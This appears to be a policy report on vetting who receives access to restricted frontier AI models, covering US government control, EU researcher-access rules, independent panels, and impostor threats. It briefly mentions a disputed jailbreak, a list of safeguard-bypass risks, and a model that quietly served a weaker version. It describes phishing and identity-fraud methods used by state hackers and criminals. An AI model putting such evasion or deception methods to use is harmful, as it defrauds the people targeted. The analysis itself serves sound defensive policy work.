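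At the United Nations, governments can block a group for years without rejecting its application. A committee of 19 countries recommends nonprofits for consultative status, which lets them attend meetings and submit statements. Any member can ask an applicant another question, and the committee then usually postpones the case to its next session. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years while members, mostly India, asked it around a hundred questions. The Committee to Protect Journalists waited four years before the committee voted against it in 2016. The committee's 54-member parent body reversed that decision two months later.

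Delay could work the same way with AI models, because Anthropic and the US government have no target time for their joint decisions on Specialized Access.

### How the US government became a gatekeeper for AI models

The US government first tried to limit who could use Mythos within weeks of its announcement. In April 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed expanding access from about 50 organizations to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, and intruders had already gained access to the model once. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone without slowing down the government's use. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) were using Mythos, so the White House was partly protecting the government's own access.

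On June 2, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order has the director of the NSA decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarks for that decision are classified. The order also created the government's 30-day early access, which is voluntary for developers. The government selects the "trusted partners" who get a model next, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

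Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. He ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic saw no simple way to cut off only foreign nationals, so it cut off all its customers. According to RUSI, the government and the company disagreed about a possible jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, looked at an analysis of the research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

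The government eased the suspension in stages. On June 26 it sent Anthropic a letter allowing more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 stayed offline longer and returned after weeks of negotiations.

OpenAI announced on the same day that only a small group of partners approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that there were about 20 partners and that OpenAI did not name them. The company had agreed to the limit at the administration's request but said the process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that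 officials were choosing companies one by one: "No law. No process. No oversight."

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws that involve AI. CNBC's sources said the White House would use it to control access to new models, including who is on the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official called participation voluntary and told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts that position with the suspension a month earlier.

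The official may have been right in a narrow sense, because the executive order doesn't require a developer to submit a model or a customer list. But a company that has just lost weeks of sales to a suspension has a strong reason to agree to the White House's next request. RUSI similarly argues that the government can also order a company to provide what it offers voluntarily.

Companies wanted to be on the trusted-partner list but struggled to find out how it worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by August 1, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. On August 4 officials went through the framework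 with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials from across the administration would carry out the reviews instead of a single office, so a rejected applicant might not know whom to ask. It remained unclear who the trusted partners were and whether foreign governments could join them.

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favors the biggest developers, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. Two days after news of the letter broke, CBS News reported that the framework was still secret.

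By late 2026 the government's formal role looked smaller than CNBC's sources had predicted, at least at Anthropic. The company's published rules give the government a role only in Specialized Access. However, the executive order still lets officials choose who gets early access to unreleased models.

As with Glasswing, none of the publicly named recipients is a news organization, court or watchdog group. Reports on the unnamed ones mention only companies, agencies and other "institutions". There is also no public case of the administration refusing a newsroom. A newspaper that wanted to become a trusted partner would not know what to put in its application or where to send it.

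### The government's case

The best argument for government selection is that intelligence agencies know things a company cannot find out. They may have evidence that a foreign spy service secretly funds a nonprofit, or that a hacking group has broken into a newsroom's email. They can also compare applications across companies, so an impostor that Anthropic rejects doesn't simply get in through OpenAI.

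This argument justifies warnings about particular applicants, but it doesn't require officials to draw up the whole list. An agency could receive the names of applicants who had passed every other check and object to the few it had evidence against. The agency would need to show that evidence to someone independent, since the claim that CNN's reporters threatened national security failed when a judge asked for evidence.

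Export control gives the government a second reason to claim a say in who gets access. States have long restricted the sale of weapons and codebreaking equipment abroad, and few people would want a company to decide alone which foreigners may use a powerful hacking tool. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Some leading spyware investigators, such as the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, work outside the United States. An order like Lutnick's would exclude them and the foreign staff of American newspapers, but would not affect an American who ran a fake news site.

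The government also has a democratic mandate that AI companies lack, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. That mandate is a good justification for public rules passed by a legislature. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, under which an EU office can also demand access to models, but on a legal basis that anyone can read. American voters cannot hold a president responsible for a list and criteria they have never seen. They also rely on reporters to learn how the government behaves, so winning one election can't entitle a president to choose who reports on him before the next.

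The administration also has an interest in weak scrutiny. It uses these models and has fought with Anthropic over how it can use them. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The press-pass cases show that the administration has recently excluded news organizations over their coverage and cited security as the reason, though they don't prove that it would keep restricted models from its critics.

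A developer has a conflict of interest too, though mainly about its own products. Officials could be better placed than Anthropic to judge a group that wants to test Anthropic's safety claims, and Anthropic could be better placed to judge a newsroom that investigates the Pentagon. The government's conflict is wider, because reporters investigate nearly everything it does. It also has more ways to punish critics, as the networks learned when the Justice Department began its investigation.

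### What published criteria, reasons and appeals would change

The White House could publish its criteria for recipients and still keep its tests of models classified. A hacker might learn something useful from the exact test score at which a model is considered dangerous, but not from a rule that applicants must control their devices and have no sanctioned owners. *Sherrill* suggests that the rule could let officials refuse an applicant who poses a serious risk of misusing the model or letting others get it, without listing every way this might happen.

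Published criteria also make favoritism easier to spot. Because the Pentagon's policy was public, reporters could ask why it allowed Loomer's tip line. The department had to answer, and anyone could compare that answer with its treatment of the Post. But Georgia's 20 percent threshold was also public, and published White House criteria could exclude watchdogs as thoroughly as the developers' criteria do, unless they included scrutinizing powerful organizations as an accepted purpose.

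Written reasons let an applicant correct mistakes. Sherrill might have explained his arrest in a single letter if he had known about the objection in 1966. With AI models, written reasons would also help show who made the decision. If officials had to put every objection in writing, a rejected newspaper would know whether to complain to Anthropic or sue the government, and it would have the evidence of pressure it needs under *Vullo*. If the reason is classified, the applicant could get a summary and a judge could read the rest.

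An appeal is useful only if it is quick and the people who hear it can order access. CNN's reporters were back in the White House within a week, while the AP's case was still undecided nine months after its exclusion. If silence after, say, 30 days counted as a refusal that the applicant could challenge, the deadline would also prevent the endless questions that applicants face at the UN. New applicants should probably have to wait for the result, because an exploit that someone has already written, unlike a press pass, can't be taken back.

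None of this would stop a government that keeps rewriting its rules, as the Pentagon did after losing in court, or a company that refuses access on its own initiative. A developer that fears another suspension can exclude a newspaper that criticizes the government before any official asks, and the newspaper would then have no government decision to appeal.

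## When an independent body checks the applicants

A newspaper that investigates both Anthropic and the White House has reason to distrust either as gatekeeper. It might prefer an independent intermediary, a body separate from both the developer and the government of the day that assesses applicants. Many organizations describe themselves as independent, and five questions help to test the description:

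- Who appoints the people who decide, and can anyone remove them for an unwelcome decision?
- Who pays, and can the payer stop?
- Can the body compel a developer to give access, or only recommend it?
- Can an applicant or a developer sue it?
- Who hears appeals?

How an intermediary's funding is set matters more than who provides it. A developer can safely pay for the intermediary if a formula sets the amount and the developer can't stop paying after it loses a case. The intermediary also needs the power to compel companies to follow its decisions. This is easy to overlook when its members are honest and it has its own money, but without that power, companies can ignore it.

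### Researcher access under Article 40

The European Union has built the fullest working example, for social media data. Researchers used to rely on access that platforms gave voluntarily and could withdraw. Twitter, for example, ended its free data service for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to data from the very large platforms covered by Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act, and from search engines of that size.

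Researchers apply to the company for data already visible to the public. For internal data, such as the results of experiments on users or records of what moderators removed, they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that oversees platforms in each EU country. The law requires coordinators to act without instructions from companies or governments.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, sets out the procedure for internal data. The research must concern "systemic risks" to the EU, such as election manipulation or the spread of illegal content. Each applicant must:

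- belong to a research organization, meaning a university or another body that does research as its main aim and not for profit
- declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project
- disclose who funds the project
- explain why the research needs these data and for how long
- identify the risks to security, confidentiality and personal data, and describe how to control them
- promise to publish the results free of charge

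The first condition excludes most newsrooms and admits a watchdog group only if research is its main aim. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* explains that applicants can live outside the EU.

Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, which gives a first opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. That coordinator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is effectively an order. The request states when access begins and ends and what form it takes. For sensitive data, the coordinator can insist on a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyze the data without taking a copy away. The system's operator must give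 each researcher a separate login, keep records of who did what, and supply enough computing power for the project.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create serious weaknesses in its security or its protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. It also has to propose another way of giving access. Under the regulation, commercial considerations can justify a change in how researchers see the data but not an automatic refusal. The coordinator then has another 15 days to decide.

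A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator checks that the mediator is independent and may decline to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The process lasts about seven and a half months if every step takes its full time. Either side can go to court at any point. In Ireland, a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to use the appeal routes in the country's broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. A rejected researcher gets written reasons but no right to mediation.

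Coordinators do well on the five questions, mostly because they can compel platforms to provide access. Under the same Irish law, a platform "shall provide access" once the regulator has issued a request (Law Reform Commission, *Broadcasting Act 2009*, 2009). The European Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Digital Services Act up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

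### The first year of applications

The system has worked much less well in practice. The application portal opened on October 28, 2025, and a team from two Dutch universities applied the same day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. On February 19, 2026, the Irish regulator refused the application, on five of seven points (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

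The team's members worked full time at the universities, but it had failed to prove that they were researchers because the documents were in the wrong language. Ireland accepts only English and Irish, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team had also said too little about its commercial independence, its security, its need for the data and what it would publish. It had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to govern the application, but learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion. The team had these problems even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

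Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They treated the application like a grant proposal, and now think it needs a university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff from the start. They also defend strict checks for data this sensitive. But if specialists at two universities can fail five of seven tests, a small human-rights group would probably fail too.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September they had still approved none, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). The ordinary 80 working days had run out for all 49 by then, so each application had been refused or withdrawn, or was overdue.

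Some of this comes from being first. After running a pilot, the European Digital Media Observatory predicted a significant learning curve for everyone involved (EDMO, 2024), and the Dutch team applied before much of the guidance existed. Staffing may be a more lasting problem. In September 2025, Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services (Coimisiún na Meán, *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025), because so many technology companies have their EU base there. *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reports that Germany keeps giving its coordinator more laws to enforce but plans no new posts for platform oversight.

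Researchers who want public data apply to the companies and do get decisions, but their chances of approval depend on the company. Bruns, reporting on another talk, notes that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about the same share. Differences between the applicants probably don't explain such a wide gap. X also received the first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers.

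Article 40 will soon cover ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. A researcher might then ask for data on how ChatGPT answers questions about an election, which would come close to access to logs. But Article 40 provides access to data, and it would not oblige OpenAI to let anyone use a model with fewer safeguards.

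### Social Science One

An earlier project had a similar structure but no law behind it. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in April 2018, soon after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook held, and decide which to offer. Other researchers would then propose projects, and the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, would organize the peer review. Facebook could neither pick the researchers nor approve their papers. Several foundations with different politics, including Hewlett, Knight and Charles Koch, paid for the project so that Facebook would not be funding it.

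In its appointments and funding, this arrangement was about as independent as a national regulator, but the organizers could not make Facebook release the data. They had expected the main dataset to take two months, and it took about twenty. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy. That was a real difficulty so soon after Cambridge Analytica, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide how much delay it justified. Researchers who had won grants in the spring of 2019 were left waiting for data. That summer the funders threatened to leave, which was the strongest measure available, but leaving would have hurt the researchers more than Facebook.

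The dataset came out in February 2020 and covered about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. Facebook had added random noise to protect users' privacy, which made small effects harder to detect. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had just published. Facebook then admitted that it had left out the users whose political leanings it could not identify, about half of its American users. These were the people least interested in politics, and researchers had been using the data to study polarization.

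Facebook apologized and called this a technical error, and there is no good evidence that it was anything else. A law wouldn't have prevented the mistake but might have exposed it sooner, since Article 40 projects come with codebooks and records of changes to the data, and a platform that supplies bad data risks a fine. Persily later campaigned for an American law that would force platforms to share data with vetted researchers.

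An AI version of Social Science One could fail in the same way. A developer could promise a panel the full model but supply one that quietly passes some requests to a weaker version, as Fable 5 briefly did. The panel would need the right to check which model its applicants were using.

### Certifiers that already exist

Some organizations already verify news outlets and nonprofits for advertisers, software companies and social networks, so an intermediary for AI would not have to start by doing this itself.

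| | Journalism Trust Initiative | TechSoup | International Fact-Checking Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group | A nonprofit in San Francisco, with partners abroad | The Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida |
| Certifies | News outlets | Nonprofits that want donated or discounted technology | Fact-checking organizations |
| Criteria | Open ownership, editorial independence, procedures for accuracy and corrections | Legal registration and public-benefit work | Nonpartisanship; openness about sources, funding and methods; honest corrections |
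| Check | A published self-assessment, then an outside audit | Official registers and documents | An outside assessor reviews published work, then a board votes |
| Cost to the applicant | Self-assessment free; the outlet normally pays for the audit | Usually free, though some products carry a fee | An application fee |

Each of these checks leaves gaps. The Journalism Trust Initiative audits an outlet's procedures, not its stories, so a newsroom with an excellent corrections policy could pass and still publish inaccurate stories. It also doesn't suit freelancers, who have no newsroom to audit. TechSoup relies on official registers, so it repeats any mistakes in them. In 2015 the US Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the tax agency, sampled groups that had won charity status with a new short form and found that 37 percent did not meet a basic legal requirement for that status.

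The fact-checking network looks most closely at the work itself, but it has also missed problems. It had certified the well-known fact-checking site Snopes, whose co-founder turned out in 2021 to have plagiarized dozens of news articles. In 2019 it investigated another member, Science Feedback, over a check of an anti-abortion video and found that the site should have disclosed its reviewers' ties to abortion-rights groups.

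The network's certificate also gave its members little protection when a company stopped recognizing it. Meta paid fact-checkers to review posts on Facebook and Instagram, and used only fact-checkers the network had certified. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and announced the end of the program in the United States, where it closed that spring. The American members were still certified, but they lost their role on the platforms and, in many cases, much of their income. Meta didn't have to show that any of them had broken the network's rules.

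None of these certificates covers security or the need for access, but they can spare the intermediary the first part of the work.

### A process for AI access

Suppose a watchdog group wants six weeks of access to Mythos to test a claim Anthropic has made about the model. A process built from these parts could work as follows.

1. A certifier confirms that the group exists, does the work it describes and is independent of Anthropic. TechSoup could confirm the legal status, but someone else would have to read the group's publications and ask about its funders. A freelancer could submit published investigations, and a court would only need to confirm its order.
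2. A security assessor checks who will use the model, on which devices, and what will happen to dangerous outputs. If the group's own computers aren't good enough, the assessor can require it to work in a secure facility, as coordinators can under Article 40.
3. Anthropic gets ten working days to object, and only on stated grounds of misuse. It might have evidence that a named user has sold exploits, or show that the plan would leave working attack code on a shared drive. It must suggest a safer arrangement where one exists. It can't object because the project might embarrass it. Government agencies with evidence against the group would use the same procedure.
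4. A neutral panel reads the file, decides within ten working days and gives written reasons. Different people hear appeals.

Some courts already allow objections like the developer's, letting a party oppose the other side's expert before that expert sees the party's secrets. During the project, Anthropic could suspend access immediately if it saw an attack under way, but the panel would review the suspension within days, and only the panel could end the project.

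For the second step, the assessor could use the framework in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report that draws on 39 experts. It sorts the dangers of outside access into seven types, including theft of the model, bypassed safeguards, stolen credentials, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the work has ended. It then rates each danger for six kinds of access, from sending prompts to examining the model's internals, and assigns control of it to the developer, the evaluator or both. An assessor could therefore demand much less from a group that only sends prompts than from one that receives the model's internals. The framework is for professional evaluators, so somebody would have to adapt it for newsrooms and courts.

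The panel also needs a source of authority. The best would be a law like Article 40, with fines for developers that ignore a decision. Without one, developers could sign a contract that lasts several years, sets their payments by formula and lets approved applicants enforce it in court. A contract is weaker than a law because developers can refuse to sign or renew it, but it would still have given Social Science One's researchers grounds to sue after the first missed deadline.

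### How the process could fail

A developer that can't choose the applicants may try to influence the people who do. The panel's members should therefore come from several appointing bodies, such as a judges' association, a press-freedom group and a society of security researchers, and serve a single non-renewable term. The security assessors are harder to protect from this influence, because the firms that understand frontier models often work for the companies that make them. Google supported the RUSI report, for instance. Google's support doesn't make the report's advice wrong, but a panel should know who paid for the standards it applies.

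An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty plants met the limits. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. An intermediary could do the same by having the panel assign the assessor, pay from a common fund and recheck a sample of files.

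The process can be slow. If the assessor takes three weeks, the whole process takes about seven for a group that already has its certificate. Article 40 shows that such a timetable means little without enough staff. A developer that misses its deadline should lose the right to object. If the panel is late, the applicant should be able to go straight to appeal.

**Bias toward large institutions.** The Dutch researchers' advice to involve lawyers, security officers and data managers makes sense for a university, but a five-person newsroom has none of these people. Bruns also lists formal information-security standards among the requirements for Article 40, and meeting them can cost more than a small group's whole budget. The intermediary could use the common fund to run a secure facility with its own staff and lend it to applicants. This would be better than lowering the standards, because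 small groups can be targets for theft too. The intermediary could also let applicants correct simple faults, such as a document in the wrong language, within the same application. Publishing approval rates by size of organization would show whether these measures worked.

**A government may refuse to recognize the independent body.** Even some EU members have resisted the EU's Digital Services Act. In 2025 the European Commission took five of them to court because they had not appointed the coordinator the act requires or had not given it the necessary powers. The United States has also opposed the act. In December 2025 it barred several Europeans from entry, accusing them of censorship. They included the leaders of HateAid, a German group that Germany's coordinator had approved to report illegal content to platforms.

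An intermediary for American AI models would be more exposed to government interference. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to cut off foreign users of Mythos, and no private panel could overrule such an order. The panel could publish its approval and report that an official order had blocked it, which would give the applicant evidence for a lawsuit. But publicity puts little pressure on a government that is proud of the refusal, and only a law or a court judgment would fix that.

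### Several certifiers

If one certifier served everyone, its mistakes and prejudices would exclude the same people everywhere, and a hostile government would have only one organization to pressure. If there were several, a news site that one certifier considered too partisan could apply to another. A certifier in Nairobi may also recognize a serious local outlet that one in Paris has never heard of.

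Competition can also lower standards, because applicants will look for the easiest certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could choose whichever agency promised the best grade. Randomly assigning applicants to certifiers would prevent this when several certifiers cover the same kind of applicant. If only one certifier knows a region or language, the panel could instead recheck more of its files and stop accepting its certificates if too many turned out to be wrong.

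The developer must not be free to choose which body certifies applicants. Google, for example, moved the checks for its nonprofit program from TechSoup to a competitor, now called Goodstack. Switching is acceptable for a discount program, but a developer that could switch certifiers for a restricted model might keep doing so until it found one that rejected its critics.

### Quotas and lotteries

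Even a fair panel may approve more applicants than a developer can serve. The panel could rank them by merit, but rankings favor people who write good applications, and they give a biased panel another chance to exclude a critic by placing them just below the cutoff.

In 2013, a Munich court gave the 50 press seats for the trial of a neo-Nazi group member to the first outlets to apply. The group had murdered ten people, most of them of Turkish origin, but no Turkish newspaper got a seat. After one of them, Sabah, complained, Germany's constitutional court ordered the judges to provide seats for foreign media with a special connection to the victims. The Munich court started again with a lottery that reserved places for different kinds of media, including Turkish-language outlets. The women's magazine Brigitte won a seat, but the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, one of the country's leading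 newspapers, did not.

The quotas corrected a serious exclusion, and nobody could accuse the judges of picking friendly reporters. But the draw ignored how much use each outlet would make of its seat. This would matter more for AI models, because approved groups may differ greatly in how urgently they need access. A panel could admit a few clearly urgent cases first, such as a court with a trial date, and draw lots for the remaining places. Quotas could reserve some of those places for freelancers, small newsrooms and groups outside the United States. Everyone in the draw would already have passed the security check, so choosing among them by lot would not add a security risk.

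Lotteries also encourage people to enter more than once. The US government allocates H-1B visas for skilled workers by lottery, and in 2023 more than half of the entries were for people entered under more than one company's name. The following year it drew by person instead of by entry, and entries fell by more than a third. A lottery for AI access would need a similar rule that counts organizations with the same owner or main funder as one, because otherwise a company could enter many small nonprofits of its own.

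## Impostors posing as journalists, researchers and nonprofits

A panel that treats every applicant fairly can still admit someone who is lying about who they are. Spies, criminals and occasionally police already pose as journalists, researchers and nonprofit staff, because these identities give them a plausible reason to contact people. A reporter can write to a stranger, ask about sensitive work and offer to send a document without seeming odd. These identities are also hard to disprove, since most democracies don't license journalists and anyone can call themselves a researcher. Many real journalists and researchers work alone from a personal email address, so they have no colleagues who might notice someone impersonating them.

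Impostors use four methods:

- inventing an organization or a person
- stealing an identity, which means using a real person's or organization's name without controlling their accounts
- hijacking a real account, such as a scholar's or police officer's email
- applying under their own name, as a real member of the profession, and lying about the purpose

### Iranian and North Korean hackers

Most of the known impostors wanted to break into somebody's email. *Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues, 2024) describes APT42, a hacking group that the security company Mandiant believes works for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In March 2023 the group sent a video-meeting invitation from "Mona Louri", a probably fictitious human-rights activist with a Twitter account. The invitation linked to a fake Google page that collected the target's login details.

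More often, APT42 used names that people already trusted. It posed as The Washington Post, The Economist and The Jerusalem Post, and registered web addresses that were easy to misread, such as one with a "q" for the "g" in "Washington". It also posed as senior staff of well-known nonprofits, sometimes writing to a target for several weeks before asking for a login. According to The Record, one hacker posed as a well-known American journalist for 37 days before doing so. In 2022 and 2023, APT42 broke into the cloud accounts of nonprofits and legal-services organizations in the United States and Britain and took documents.

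Impostors target watchdog groups as well as pose as them. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that one of its staff members received WhatsApp messages that October from someone who pretended to work for a Lebanese think tank and invited the staff member to a conference.

The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), an advisory written with other American and South Korean agencies, describes a similarly patient North Korean group called Kimsuky. Its hackers pose as real journalists and scholars. Their first email often contains only interview questions, and they send an infected questionnaire after the expert agrees to answer. In one version, they used a South Korean scholar's name and offered 300,000 won (about $230) for completing a survey. They then sent a payment form that asked for a signature, bank details and a copy of the respondent's ID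 card. Hackers who collect copies of scholars' ID cards could later use them to try to pass an AI company's identity check, though there is no report of Kimsuky doing so.

Both groups have also hijacked real accounts. The Washington Times (2022) reported that shortly before Iran's 2021 election, APT42 used the email address of an Iran researcher at an American think tank to ask a member of an Iranian opposition group in Europe for comments on one of the researcher's articles. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the impersonation, because the address was real.

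### The FBI's Associated Press editor

In June 2007 a 15-year-old emailed bomb threats to his high school near Seattle and used foreign servers to hide his location. An FBI agent wrote to him posing as "Norm Weatherill" of the Associated Press, asked him to comment on an article, and told him that writers may not reveal their sources. The agent then sent links to a fake article and photographs with a tracking program hidden in them. When the boy clicked on the photographs, the program sent the FBI his location, and he confessed after his arrest.

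The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Impersonation of a Journalist* (2016) reports that the team had the agent pose as an editor or publisher because the supervisor thought the boy could easily verify a reporter's name. The judge who authorized the tracking program didn't know about the impersonation. FBI rules at the time required headquarters to approve the use of a real person's online identity, but not the use of an organization's name.

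The inspector general concluded that the agents' plan had not violated the FBI's undercover policies. The Associated Press objected that the findings "effectively condone" the impersonation. Since June 2016, the FBI's deputy director has had to approve such operations after consulting the deputy attorney general. Because the policy still permits them, a gatekeeper can't assume that every impostor is a criminal or a foreign spy.

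### Forged police requests

In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses after the hackers forged emergency police requests, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*. Police normally need a court order or subpoena to get this data, but in an emergency they can ask a company to hand it over voluntarily. Researchers suspected that some of the hackers were minors. The hackers had to get past a company's reviewers, as an impostor applying for a restricted model would.

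The hackers apparently sent the requests from hijacked police email accounts in several countries, and some carried forged signatures. In its guidelines, Apple wrote that it accepted requests sent from an agency's official address and "may" contact the officer's supervisor. The chat service Discord, which also handed over data, had checked that its request came from a real police account but didn't detect that a hacker controlled it.

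A security executive told Bloomberg that hijacked police email accounts sold for $10 to $50. The trade was still growing in 2024. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) described one criminal who claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries and another who sold real stolen subpoenas for buyers to copy. PayPal refused a forged request about a supposed child-trafficking case, although it included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority that supposedly issued it.

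A hacker could likewise use a court clerk's hijacked email to send an AI company a convincing order appointing a false expert. But the company can usually delay an application for a restricted model by a day while somebody phones the court, whereas the reviewers of emergency requests had to act fast because they thought someone might die.

### The app behind Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used his real identity to collect data from Facebook users. About 270,000 people installed his personality-quiz app, which he had presented as academic research. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica through his company, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

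Facebook accused Kogan of lying about the purpose. He replied that the app's terms had allowed him to sell the data, and Facebook admitted that it hadn't read all of them. Facebook had learned of the transfer from The Guardian in 2015, demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and accepted their written assurances that they had. A passport check or a call to the university would have confirmed Kogan's identity but would not have protected the data. To do that, Facebook would have needed to read his plan and find out who was paying for it.

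### False identities around AI companies in 2026

By early December 2026, no one was publicly known to have used false credentials to enter Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetted programs, but a successful impostor may go unnoticed, and a company that catches one may not announce it. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Chinese sellers get around Claude's identity check by using synthetic documents and hiring real people to lend their identity to an account. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities sell for as little as $200 on criminal marketplaces and can pass know-your-customer checks.

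Hackers have also begun to impersonate people who work on AI policy. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that wrote to specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. From July, the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that didn't exist, then sent them to a fake login page that passed their passwords and one-time codes to Microsoft and kept the resulting session. The campaign had fewer than ten targets, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). But a hijacked account at a think tank that studies AI would be a good starting point for applying to Anthropic for access.

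Mascellino reports that the same group had already written to an AI-policy analyst in February, posing as someone senior at Anthropic. Applicants therefore also need a way to check that messages about their application are really from the company, because someone waiting for a decision from Anthropic will readily open an email that seems to contain it.

Courts and legislatures have public phone numbers, which makes requests in their name easier to verify, but impostors can still misuse those names. In 2025 suspected Chinese hackers posed as the chair of the House committee on China when writing to government agencies, law firms and think tanks, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025).

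### What each check establishes

| Check | Invented organization | Stolen identity | Hijacked account | Real member, false purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID document and selfie | Little help if a real person fronts it | Usually stops it, unless the forgery is good | Stops it only if the hijacker has to show a face | No help |
| Business registry | Stops it only if nobody registered it | No help; the real organization is listed | No help | No help |
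| Institutional email | No help; the impostor owns the address | Stops it, unless the reviewer accepts a lookalike address | No help | No help |
| Hardware key | No help | No help; the impostor enrolls a new key | Prevents most hijacking of accounts that already use one | No help |
| Call to a known editor | Stops it if the reviewer insists on an editor elsewhere | Usually stops it | Usually stops it | Helps if the editor knows the project |
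| Vouching by peers | Usually stops it, unless the impostor has built a record | Stops it if peers ask the real person | Stops it if peers ask by another route | Helps occasionally |

Matching a selfie to an ID document shows that a living person resembles the photo, but not that the person is a journalist or will be the one using the account afterwards. This makes it worthwhile for an impostor to pay a stand-in to pass the check. The check is also weak against governments, since a spy service can give its officer a genuine passport in a false name.

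A business registry entry shows only that someone filed the paperwork. Requiring the organization to be at least a year old, as Anthropic does for some smaller testing firms, makes it harder to invent one but won't stop a government that plans ahead. A year of published work that other people have cited is harder to fake than a year-old registration.

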